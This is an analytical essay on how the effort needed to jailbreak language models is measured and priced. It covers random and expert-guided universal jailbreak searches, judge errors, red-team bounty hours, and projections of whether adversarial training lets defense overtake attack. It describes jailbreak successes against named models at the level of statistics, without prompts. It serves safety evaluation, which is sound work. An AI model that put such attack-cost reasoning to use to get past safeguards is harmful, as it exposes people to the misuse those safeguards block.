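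In one of the sensitivity tests, requiring a higher success rate lowers the estimated price, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. The price falls because the final test needs fewer requests, which more than offsets the longer search. The final test always looks for an improvement of ten percentage points over the required rate, and results close to 100% vary less. By the published formula, it takes about 142 requests when the required rate is 60% but only about 25 when it is 90%.

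### What judge errors do to the price

Three automated checks, all run by the same small OpenAI model, determined whether each response counted as a successful attack. To validate them, FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 responses by hand, then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. The checks agreed with the final labels on 89% of responses. They wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

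Missed successes make a universal jailbreak much harder to recognize. If the error rates are the same for every attack, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a measured success rate of only about 58%. A jailbreak must work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. The test therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks and overestimated their price.

The judge's miss rate was highest in biology, at a third of real successes. An attack that worked on every biology request would therefore average a measured success rate of 67%, too low to count as universal. This could partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok or Gemini. It can't be the whole reason, because ten of the red-teamer's attacks did qualify in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The judge may miss fewer successes when an attack draws out full, detailed answers. Both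 developers also blocked most unmodified biology requests before the model began to answer.

FAR.AI argues that these errors don't change the comparison between models, since the judge missed similar shares of real successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The labeled sample can't show how often the judge would miss real successes for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because it had none among its 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

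### What "more than $14,200" means

The leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a censored price of more than $14,200 in every domain. If none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, the true share of successful ones is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. The $14,200 bound is the cost of testing that many candidates, and the actual price could be far higher or infinite. If 10,000 candidates had been tested without a success, the bound for the same models would have been ten times as high.

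The amount is hard to reconcile with the formula. $14,200 spread over 334 candidates with 103 attempts each is 41 cents per attempt. An attacker who screens would drop most of these candidates after 8 attempts, which lowers the bound to about $1,100. Yet the published bound is $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens.

The bound for Grok's biology domain is also $14,200. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650 in total (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and took at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost less than 10 cents. At that price, the biology bound would be at most about $3,100 without screening. The researchers seem to have used the same figure for every model and attacker.

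This affects the claim that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold, because that claim compares finite prices for Grok with the $14,200 bound. With a bound of $1,100, the two unbroken models would cost at least six times Grok's median price to break. They would still rank above Grok and Gemini, and the true gap could be much larger, but the test can't show that it is a hundredfold.

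The bound also covers only this kind of search. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Other attackers have since succeeded where the test failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which had been fixed by the time access returned on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

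### What a token price measures

Dollars have several advantages over FLOPs as a measure of attacker effort. They apply to closed models, put input and output tokens on one scale, and can be compared with an attacker's budget. Almost anyone can afford a $164 attack, for example, which is hard to tell from a count of attempts.

But developers set token prices for business reasons. If Google cut Gemini's prices by 58%, the cost for a screening attacker would fall from $393 to $164 and match Grok's, even though Gemini's safeguards had not changed. FAR.AI's sensitivity tests varied the statistical settings but not the prices, so they don't show whether the ranking would stay the same if prices changed. Token prices also reflect the developer's profit margin, or its loss if it sells below cost.

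Some changes in safeguards can even make attacks cheaper. Claude Fable 5 blocked every unmodified request in the test before producing any output. Such an attempt uses no output tokens, so it can cost less than one in which the model writes a long refusal. If two models have equally rare jailbreaks, the one that blocks early can therefore look cheaper to break. Longer reasoning, by contrast, raises the price of each attempt even if it stops no attacks.

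The formula includes only the cost of the target's tokens. An attacker also needs the toolkit, a set of test requests and a way to judge the responses. FAR.AI had outside experts review half of its test requests and wrote detailed grading guides for all of the requests. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are meaningful as absolute prices only for an attacker who already has their tools.

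A price per jailbreak also leaves out what the attacker gets for the money. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard set of science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. FAR.AI cites newer research that found this loss disappearing in more capable models. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on an industry proposal to grade jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Grading the capabilities unlocked would cover what the dollar figure misses.

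At least some results for models released since July are in other units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 and 18 attempts, respectively, for one success. Multiplying these numbers by the price of an attempt would give the dollar cost of a single break, which is not comparable with the price of an attack that works on most requests in a domain.

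Developers seldom publish their defense spending, so the leaderboard's attack prices can't be plotted against it to give a balance slope. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement but doesn't say what that work cost.

### What expert guidance is worth

The red-teamer's 500 candidates did far better than the random ones. They produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI didn't include the red-teamer's labor in its prices. One way to value that labor is to estimate how much it would have cost to get the same results by random search.

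| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks per 100 random candidates | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Universal jailbreaks per 100 guided candidates | 77 | 46 |
| Extra jailbreaks found among 500 candidates | about 354 | 222 |
| Cost of finding the extra ones by random search | $20,500 | $61,700 |
| Saving for an attacker who needs only one | $53 | $267 |

The expert's guidance on these two models was worth about $82,000 to a researcher who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, but about $320 to an attacker who needs one jailbreak for each model. If the expert charges $100 an hour, the attacker should pay for at most half an hour of work on Grok and a little under three hours on Gemini.

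Even these savings are probably overestimated, because they assume that a guided candidate takes no more attempts to test than a random one. Good candidates take more attempts, since one that fails the first round in a domain takes 8, while one that passes all three takes about 100. On the other hand, the researchers used the red-teamer's one set of attacks on every model, so the labor could be spread over several targets.

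All of the guidance came from one person, and somebody else might have done much better or worse. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of skill, because the random search used building blocks that experts had already selected and adapted. The $58 therefore leaves out a good deal of labor as well.

Guidance also seems to have helped exploit the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones. Across the ten combinations of domain and breakable model, the success rates of guided and random attacks were closely correlated. The value of expertise in this test is therefore weak evidence of its value against the two unbroken models, where an expert might need to invent something outside the pool.

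### Expert hours to a first success

Working time is a more natural unit for attacks that people develop by hand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse tests on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

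The two times measure different kinds of work. Ten minutes was enough to find and exploit a weakness that was already public, whereas the later model required a new attack. If that attack had been published the day before, the expert might have broken the later model in minutes too. The time needed to break a model depends on what attackers already know, so it can drop sharply when a new attack is published, even if the model hasn't changed.

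The two models also don't establish a trend for the industry. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models. The time required also depended on the kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference that is nearly as large as the one between the two models.

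The UK AI Security Institute found little relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. It thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer put into them. That fits the 40-fold rise, but without a figure for the developer's effort, nobody can tell whether the rise took 10 times or 1,000 times as much effort.

### Total hours without a success

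Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate safeguards that check requests and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company pays outside red-teamers who break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that red-teamers spent 4,720 hours attacking the first version, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The researchers based this estimate on usage logs and checked it against a survey of participants.

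Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Testers themselves reported how long they took to develop their jailbreaks.

| System | Running cost relative to the older design | Universal jailbreaks found by testers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
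| Older design, separate checks on request and response | 100% | 4 | 27 on average for each |
| Checks each response together with its request | 150% | 1 | 100 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 27.8% | None | No time to report |
| Uses the model's internal signals as the first check | 3.5% | None | 1,736 in total |

The 1,736 hours and the 27 hours can't be compared directly. The 1,736 hours are the total time everyone spent, while the 27 hours are the average for only the people who succeeded.

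In the latest campaign, one tester worked for 30 hours before finding an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, which the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability. All testers together had worked 1,736 hours for that one discovery. An attacker who could hire the right person in advance might pay for 30 hours, but someone who doesn't know which tester will succeed should expect to pay for many more.

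The same distinction explains an apparent collapse in robustness. The first version withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, but testers later found four universal jailbreaks for the similar older design in an average of 27 hours each. Testers of the latest system made about 114 attempts an hour. If those who attacked the older design worked at the same pace, their 695,000 attempts took about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. At that rate, 4,720 hours without a success would be a little lucky but not astonishing, even if the two systems were equally strong.

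Hours without a success give a lower bound in the same way as dollars. If discoveries come at a constant rate, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak means, with 95% confidence, that one takes at least about 580 hours to find on average. The first version's bound would be about 1,600 hours, but the bound rises with the amount of testing, so the higher figure doesn't show that the first version is stronger.

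Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The rate fell from 0.019 for the older design to 0.005 for the latest, but the second figure is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The latest design is probably an improvement, but these counts aren't enough to confirm it.

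The table also shows why the compute used to run a defense can be a misleading measure of the defender's effort. The latest system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the one broken after 100 hours, yet testers found no universal jailbreak for it. On a chart of attack hours against the defender's running compute, more compute would appear to make attacks easier. The improvement came from a better design, which took research time that the paper doesn't report.

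### Skill, learning and automation

Unlike a FLOP, an hour of work varies with the attacker's skill and knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The testers' knowledge also changes between campaigns. For the last two systems in the table, Anthropic gave participants practice questions with grading guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. The practice material made the testers more efficient, so they probably achieved more per hour on the newer systems than on the older ones.

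Tools make an even bigger difference to how much an attacker can do in an hour. A pace of 114 attempts an hour is about one every 32 seconds, which suggests that many participants used scripts. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the system whose first check uses less compute, with substantial effort and automated tools. The "none" in the table therefore applies only to testers in the reward program.

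*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues, argues that human red-teaming scales badly because it relies on creativity and costly oversight. It also notes that people often miss strange-looking but effective inputs that automated searches find. FAR.AI's toolkit is one way around the scaling problem. Experts put their knowledge into software once, and each later search costs only tokens. An attack that would have been counted as several hours of skilled work before the toolkit existed is now counted as $58.

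### Converting between hours, dollars and FLOPs

To calculate the total cost of an attack that uses both people and computers, a researcher has to choose rates for converting labor and computing into a common unit. The next table assumes that an expert earns $100 an hour, an attempt on a closed model costs 5 cents, and a rented H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 490 trillion operations per second.

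| What $100 buys | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expert labor | 1 hour |
| Attempts on a closed model | 2,000 |
| Rented computing | 50 chip-hours, or about 9 × 10^19 FLOPs |

At these rates, the 7 hours in the UK institute's test cost $700, the same as 14,000 attempts. An automated search is cheaper if it can find an equally good jailbreak in fewer attempts. For $100, the rented chips could run roughly half a million GCG steps against a 7-billion-parameter model, but the resulting attack is useful against a closed model only if it transfers.

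Labor can easily make up most of the cost. At 114 attempts an hour, a tester in Anthropic's latest campaign would use $5.70 worth of attempts for every $100 of working time, so counting only tokens would leave out about 95% of the cost. The reward is also a poor substitute for wages. Even if somebody had won the full $35,000, that would have been about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours, and most participants would have received nothing.

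Converting hours to dollars at a fixed rate multiplies the hours by a constant, which leaves the balance slope unchanged. The slope does change if the mix of labor and computing shifts as defenses improve. Suppose a defender spends 100 times as much, and an attack that took 100 attempts and 10 minutes of expert time now takes 1,000 attempts and 7 hours. Counting only the attempts, the attacker's cost rises from $5 to $50, and the balance slope is 0.5. With labor included, the cost rises from about $22 to $750, and the slope is about 0.77. If a tool later replaces the expert, most of that extra protection disappears, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

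## How far these choices can move a crossover

On logarithmic axes, most of these choices shift or tilt the line that relates attack effort to defense effort. The closer the line's slope is to 1, the further the same shift or tilt moves the crossover.

### Where a line meets parity

Take the power law log A = log k + b × log D, with attack and defense in the same unit. At the parity point A equals D, so

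log D at parity = log k / (1 − b).

Suppose the slope b is 0.8, and an attack takes 10 units of effort when the defender has spent 1 unit, so log k is 1. Parity is then 1 / 0.2 = 5 decades (factors of ten) above 1 unit, or 100,000 units. If a researcher counts attack effort in a way that makes it ten times higher, log k becomes 2 and parity moves to 10 decades, or 10 billion units. In general, multiplying attack effort by c moves parity by log c / (1 − b) decades.

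| Balance slope | Parity if an attack takes 10 units at 1 unit of defense | Parity if it takes 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 decades | 6.7 decades |
| 0.8 | 5 decades | 10 decades |
| 0.9 | 10 decades | 20 decades |
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 1.1 | 10 decades below the 1-unit level | 20 decades below |

When the slope is below 1, an attack takes more effort than the defense before parity and less after it. When the slope is above 1, the order is reversed. When the slope is exactly 1, the ratio of attack effort to defense effort is constant, so neither side overtakes the other.

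An error of 0.1 in the slope moves parity about as much as a tenfold error in attack effort. With log k at 1, a slope of 0.7 puts parity at 3.3 decades, and a slope of 0.9 puts it at 10. A slope estimated from two copies of a model whose defense compute differs by a factor of 100 can be off by about 0.2 through chance alone. If the measured slope is 0.8, the true slope could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so parity could come as early as 2.5 decades or not at all.

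Parity also depends on the attack success rate that counts as a break. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with the balance plot, used a target of 5% for movie reviews, while the 2025 version used 2% for spam. If the log-odds line has a slope of 1, reaching 5% takes 2.6 times as many iterations as reaching 2%. With a balance slope of 0.8, that difference moves parity by about two orders of magnitude.

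These examples assume that the researcher knows the attack effort exactly at 1 unit of defense and is unsure only of the slope. Real measurements may lie much closer to parity. If they center on 3 decades in the first example, slopes of 0.7 and 0.9 put parity at 4.3 and 7 decades, a much narrower range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of a model's training loss, where uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the data on a logarithmic scale.

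In the balance plot, parity would fall before the first data point. The saved models faced attacks of at most 128 iterations, while even the smallest model's first training round takes about 1,800 (200 emails with 9 iterations each), so the defender has used at least 14 times as much compute as the attacker at every point. On a curve with a slope of 0.8, parity would come at least 5.7 orders of magnitude earlier in defender compute, when the defender had used less than it takes to run the model once over one email. For a single attacked input, the attacker therefore uses less compute than the defender from the first round, and more training on the same model only widens the gap.

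### What each choice moves

| Choice | Parity point | Balance slope | Trend across model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs or dollars | Moves if the two sides pay different prices per FLOP | Changes if the attacker's price per FLOP changes as defense grows | Changes if the price per FLOP depends on model size |
| Dividing by pretraining compute | Stays at the same number of FLOPs for each model | Stays the same | Changes unless the slope is exactly 1 |
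| Log-odds or raw success rate | Moves only if researchers read the target off a fitted curve | Changes if the curve fits weakly and strongly defended models differently | Can change which model's attacks seem to improve faster |
| Limit on attack iterations | Moves if the slope does | Falls if researchers drop or cap attacks that reach the limit | Can reverse between equal iterations and equal FLOPs |
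| Per-input or reusable attack | Moves with the number of attacked inputs if each needs a new search | Changes if stronger defenses make attacks less reusable | Changes if larger models attract more attacks, or if attacks carry over from smaller ones |
| Human labor | Moves, in a direction that depends on whose labor the study counts | Changes if labor becomes a larger or smaller part of the attacker's effort as defense grows | Changes if larger models take more or less labor to attack |

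The number of attacked inputs probably affects the parity point most, because it can vary so much. With a slope of 0.8, counting 10,000 separately attacked inputs instead of one moves the parity point by 20 decades. This puts the defender ahead throughout the balance plot if every attack there takes more than a handful of iterations. Most of the shift disappears if the same attack can be reused across inputs.

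Choices that change the slope are harder to correct afterward than an omitted constant factor, which a reader can multiply back in. If a study capped its longest attacks, or didn't record labor that grew with the defense, the reader needs the original data to correct the slope.

### Growth that small models hide

On logarithmic axes, effort may rise more steeply as models get larger. Canale proves that this happens when effort is the sum of several power laws. A straight line fitted to small models then underestimates the effort for large ones.

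For example, suppose the defense compute needed for a model with N billion parameters is 9 × N^0.5 + N^1.2. The last column gives the estimates from a straight line through the values at the first two sizes.

| Model size | Total needed | Part that comes from N^1.2 | Local exponent | Predicted from the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 10% | 0.57 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 44 | 36% | 0.75 | 44 |
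| 100 billion | 341 | 74% | 1.02 | 196 |
| 1 trillion | 4,266 | 93% | 1.15 | 870 |

The local exponent, the slope at one size, is the average of the two exponents weighted by each part's share of the total. It rises with size because the faster-growing part makes up a growing share of the total. If all models train on the same text, defense's share of pretraining compute starts to grow at just under 100 billion parameters. The fitted exponent of 0.65 implies that this share keeps shrinking, and the fit's prediction for 1 trillion parameters is too low by a factor of five.

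Canale's data contain hints of this steepening. For the spam classifiers, a curved fit bends upward, though the bend is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the experiments that trained Qwen2.5 models not to choose risky answers, the exponent is 0.48 across all sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A curved fit gives a local exponent of 0.99 for the 72-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.33.

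The proof assumes that every part is positive, that each follows its own power law at all sizes, and that the parts add up. But real corrections overlap, so their costs don't simply add. When Canale trained the Qwen2.5 models to choose fewer false answers, the models also chose risky answers 16 percentage points less often on average. The bias can also reverse if some kinds of failure level off or disappear in large models, because a fit on small models can then overestimate the cost for large ones.

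The bias also reverses for attack effort. An attacker who needs only one way in can use whichever attack takes the least effort, so attack effort is the minimum of several power laws instead of their sum, and its slope flattens as defense increases. Suppose one attack takes D^0.9 units of effort and another takes 30 × D^0.3, where D is the number of units of defense. Up to 100 units of defense, the first attack takes less effort and the slope is 0.9. Extending that line to 10,000 units gives an attack effort of about 4,000, but an attacker who switches to the second attack needs only about 480.

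Measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues show how much this could matter across model sizes. From the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, GCG's compute rose 20-fold, while the templates' rose only 2.8-fold. The templates took less compute against both models, so a sensible attacker would use them and face the smaller increase. For both attack and defense, fits to small models therefore probably err in the defender's favor. Layered safeguards could be an exception. If an attacker has to defeat several of them separately, the effort adds up for the attacker too, and attack effort rises more steeply.

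### How many model sizes a slope needs

Canale also gives a formula for how precisely a study can measure an exponent. For m model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over W decades, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

t × σ / √S, where S = (W × ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1)).

Here σ is the typical scatter of the costs around the fitted line, in natural logarithms. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution. It is 3.2 for five sizes and falls to about 2 as the number of sizes grows. The next table uses the scatter from the spam analysis, σ = 0.59, or a factor of about 1.8.

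| Model sizes | Range of sizes | Uncertainty in the exponent | Largest scatter that allows ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 decades | ±0.52 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 2.5 decades | ±0.27 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 2.5 decades | ±0.18 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 2.5 decades | ±0.10 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 5 decades | ±0.14 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 5 decades | ±0.09 | 0.66 |

With this much scatter, a study whose model sizes span 2.5 orders of magnitude needs about 50 sizes to measure the exponent to within 0.1, and Pythia has ten. Doubling the range on the logarithmic scale halves the uncertainty, while going from 8 sizes to 16 over the same range reduces it by only about a third. A few very large models therefore improve the estimate more than many small ones do, though they are far more expensive to train.

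Repeating the training at each size also helps if the scatter comes from chance differences between runs. Canale's spam analysis has two runs at each of eight sizes, which is why its published uncertainty is ±0.18 instead of ±0.27. Repeated runs also help avoid false signs of steepening. When Canale trained Qwen2.5 models not to just agree with the user's stated view, the only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed so many examples that the exponent between 32 and 72 billion was 4.1. Two more runs at 72 billion needed no more examples than the 14- and 32-billion models, and the rise mostly disappeared.

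The formula also applies to a balance slope if the points are separately trained models with different amounts of defense. But even an uncertainty of ±0.1 in the slope doesn't locate parity precisely. In the first example, parity could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 decades away.

### Testing the projected advantage for defense

The 2024 version of the study concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve robustness, even for larger models. The 2025 version is more hopeful and projects an advantage for defense. Canale's reanalysis of data from Howe and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the model size at which that advantage would begin.

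Making the 2.6-billion-parameter spam filter robust enough that a 128-iteration attack succeeds on at most 10% of inputs takes about 0.03% of pretraining compute. With 500-token emails, one such attack takes about 0.0009%, so the defender uses about 32 times as much compute as the attacker. The defender's share falls as N^−0.40, where N is the number of parameters. The attacker's share stays the same because all Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. At that rate, the ratio would reach 1 at about 15 trillion parameters, another 3.8 orders of magnitude in model size.

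| Assumption | Projected size crossover |
|---|---|
| Defender's share falls as N^−0.40, one attacked input | 15 trillion parameters |
| Share falls as N^−0.58, one end of Canale's interval | 1 trillion |
| Share falls as N^−0.22, the other end | 19 quadrillion |
| Ten attacked inputs, with a new search on each | 50 billion |
| Attack that needs a tenth of the compute | 5 quadrillion |

With a hundred attacked inputs, the defender is already ahead at 2.6 billion parameters. The last row assumes only the attacker has the better attack. If the defender can train against it, effort may fall by the same factor on both sides, which would leave the crossover unchanged.

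The training method also sets a minimum for defense compute that the straight line doesn't include. The 2.6-billion-parameter model needed only about one round of training, which takes about 3,800 attack iterations (200 emails with 19 iterations each). A developer who keeps this method can't go below one round, so defense compute stays about 30 times that of a 128-iteration attack, however large the model gets. To match the attack's compute, the developer would have to search for only 16 training attacks of 8 iterations each. A very large model might learn enough from 16 emails, but nobody has tested this.

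Defense could also overtake attack if a single round made larger models much more robust. An attack on one email would then have to take more than 3,800 iterations to reach its target success rate, 30 times as many as the longest attack in the data.

The table separates what the study measured from what the projection adds.

| What must stay the same | What the study measured | What the projection assumes |
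|---|---|---|
| The benefit of size | Curves for nine models up to 6.7 billion parameters tend to move up and to the left | They keep moving as fast for much larger models |
| The amount of training text | Every Pythia model saw 300 billion tokens | More text for larger models doesn't cancel the gain |
| The attack | GCG, with the added string at the end | Attackers find nothing that works much better on large or well-defended models |
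| The number of attacks | Compute for one input at a 2% success rate | Attackers don't start reusing their attacks more |
| The range of defense effort | About 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute | The slope doesn't fall further with more training |

The condition on training text is the most likely to fail, because developers often give larger models more text. Attack effort then has to rise faster with model size for the defender to gain. The condition on the attack is already doubtful, because the balance slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

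The gap between attacker and defender compute may never close, even if it keeps narrowing as models grow. At an initial rate of N^−0.40, the first tenfold increase in model size narrows the gap by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 decades (powers of ten). If each further tenfold increase narrows it by half as many decades as the one before, the total narrowing cannot exceed 0.8 decades, a factor of about 6. If the gap started at 32-fold, the defender would still use at least five times as much compute as the attacker.

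### The case for extrapolating anyway

A developer choosing safeguards for the next model has to assume something about how that model will respond to attacks, and a measured trend is a better basis than a guess. Some trends in language models have also held over wide ranges. For example, Canale cites earlier work in which training loss followed power laws over more than seven orders of magnitude.

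The robustness data also passed a small test of this kind. When Canale fitted the spam trend without the largest model, the prediction interval for that model contained the results of both its training runs. But the test extrapolated over only about a doubling in model size, and the interval was probably wide.

The direction of a trend is also much easier to establish than the location of a crossover. Throughout Canale's interval, the defender's share falls as model size increases, but the projected crossover ranges from 1 trillion to 19 quadrillion parameters. Howe and colleagues mostly claim only a direction. They write that "if the trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage", which is a reasonable summary of their plot as long as readers notice the condition.

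Studies of training loss give some guidance on how far to trust such a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that fits to small models predicted results well across one order of magnitude. Beyond that, small differences between samples grew into large differences between forecasts, even though each fit used 128 training runs.

Crossovers are especially hard to predict because they depend on two curves. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted loss curves to compare models and predicted a crossover between 4,000 and 5,000 on its compute scale. The actual crossover was between 200 and 300, so the prediction was too high by a factor of at least 13, even though the fits captured the overall trend.

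Sudden changes in a trend are harder to predict, because more data from before the change may not help. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) studied how well a model learns four-digit addition as it trains on more examples. Performance starts to improve much faster at about 415 examples, but the researchers could predict the later results only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. They conclude that if a change is sharp enough, even unlimited training runs from well before it can't give a perfect forecast. A new kind of attack could cause a similar change in a robustness trend.

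One order of magnitude therefore seems like a sensible limit for extrapolating from the spam data. Under the fitted trend, growing the model from 2.6 to 26 billion parameters would reduce the defender's compute from 32 to about 13 times the attacker's, or to between 8 and 19 times over Canale's interval. Even that would require a smaller training round than Howe and colleagues used.
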